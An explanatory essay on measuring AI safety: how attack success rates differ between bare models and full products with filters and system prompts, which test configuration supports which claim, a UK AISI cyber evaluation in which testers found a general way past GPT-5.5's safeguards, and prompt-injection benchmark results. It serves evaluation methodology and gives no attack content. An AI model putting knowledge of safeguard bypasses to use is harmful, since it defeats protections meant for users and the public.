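Someone buying a consumer product needs a test of the product as sold, with its default filters, system prompt and fallbacks, and needs to know how often it refuses harmless requests. A buyer signing a contract for several years might also ask for the model's score on its own, in case the filters change, but the provider will probably replace the model in that time too.

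A developer who can adjust the filters has more use for scores of both the whole system and the model alone, because the provider's default result won't apply once the settings change. Even a different system prompt can reverse a ranking. Anthropic turned off production safeguards when it measured how often its models responded harmlessly to single harmful requests.

| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai system prompt |
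|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% |

Of the three models, Fable 5.1 is the worst without a system prompt and the best with one. A developer who chose it for its claude.ai score and then used it with no safety instructions would have picked the wrong model on this measure. The grading was deliberately strict, and many answers marked harmful discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail, so the models may differ less in real danger than in their scores. The developer's safest course is to test the exact configuration they plan to release, then test it again with the filters at the lowest setting their customers could choose.

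A regulator has to consider both what the public can do with a product and what could happen if its safeguards failed. AISI, a research body rather than a regulator, kept these questions apart for GPT-5.5 by assessing the model's cyber capability and its safeguards separately, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In the capability tests, GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of expert-level tasks and completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of 10 attempts. AISI stressed that these results don't necessarily reflect what ordinary users can do with the model.

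In the safeguard assessment, AISI's testers found a general way past the protections. OpenAI then updated the protections, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. A regulator would therefore know that the model was capable of serious attacks but not how well the released product prevented them. Combining the two assessments into one "safety score" would have hidden that gap.

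Neither assessment isolates the model's alignment. The capability tests weren't designed to measure it. OpenAI lists the model's safety training as one of the safeguards, along with a conversation monitor and action against individual accounts, so getting past the safeguards means getting past training and filters together. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the same 32-step attack in three of 10 attempts but gives no result for safeguards, so a regulator couldn't use it to judge the risk from a protected product.

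Finally, a researcher comparing training methods needs to test the models without filters, because a filter can hide most of the difference between them. Suppose a new method cuts model ASR from 20% to 10%. With no filter, about 200 probes per model would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. If an input filter passes only 15% of probes, regardless of how the models would respond, the system ASRs fall to 3% and 1.5%. Detecting that difference with the same reliability would take about 1,500 probes per model.

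The researcher could put both models behind the same input filter and send them the same fixed probes. Roughly the same probes should then reach each model, which makes the comparison fair. But the result covers only requests that this filter misses. For closed models, this may be the best an outsider can do. Anthropic now requires external evaluations to run with its blocking classifiers on, as part of tighter security for outside testing. That is understandable after the incidents of July 2026, but outside researchers must therefore rely on Anthropic's results with the classifiers off, or on open models.

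### Matching the claim to the configuration

| Claim | Configuration to test | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| This product rarely gives its users harmful answers | The product as sold, with default filters, system prompt and fallbacks | System ASR, with the date of the test |
| My application is safe at my settings | The provider's system with the developer's own prompt, tools and filter settings | System ASR and refusals of harmless requests |
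| The model would refuse even if the filters failed | The deployed model version and system prompt, with filters off | Model ASR |
| One training method produces better refusals than another | Both models with no filters and the same prompt, probes and judge | Difference in model ASR |
| The filter makes this product safer | The same model and probes, with the filter on and off | Change in ASR and in refusals of harmless requests |
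| The model could help with a serious attack | Filters off, preferably with a version trained not to refuse | Capability score |
| The safeguards keep that capability from the public | The released safeguards, against attackers who adapt to them | Whether attackers succeed, and with how much effort |

The third and fourth claims both need a test without filters, but a provider can support one without supporting the other. A model's excellent refusal rate might come from a careful system prompt. That would be enough for the third claim as long as the prompt stays in place, but it wouldn't show that the training method was any better.

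### Rankings that mix configurations

Suppose a public leaderboard lists system A with its filter at an ASR of 3%, system B's model with no filter at 10%, and system A's model with its filter off at 15%. Without labels, readers would see three competitors, even though the first and last entries use the same model.

Such a ranking can't support a claim about alignment, because a low ASR may come from a filter. It also can't support a claim about products, because B's developer might sell the model behind a good filter of its own, and customers would then never use the bare model that scored 10%. With labels, readers can at least compare filtered systems with each other and bare models with each other.

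Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark shows how difficult this is. Its main figure is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts. Anthropic reports 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer in its comparison. OpenAI reports 8.5% for Astra on a nearly identical set of attacks.

Gray Swan tested Fable with its cybersecurity and biology classifiers on but without its injection detectors. Anthropic understands that the other developers' models were tested through their public interfaces, which may or may not have extra safeguards. OpenAI describes its Astra version as "safeguards-enabled" but doesn't list the safeguards beside the result. The 1.0% is therefore a score for Fable with some of its safeguards, not for the model alone or for Anthropic's best-protected products, and these descriptions don't show whether the rival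 figures are for comparable systems.

Anthropic publishes enough detail to check whether Fable's low score is due to the substitute model, Opus 4.8, which answered in 23% of the runs. Attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs Opus 4.8 answered and in four of the 5,471 that Fable handled itself. Both rates are below 0.1%, so the substitute model doesn't account for the low score.
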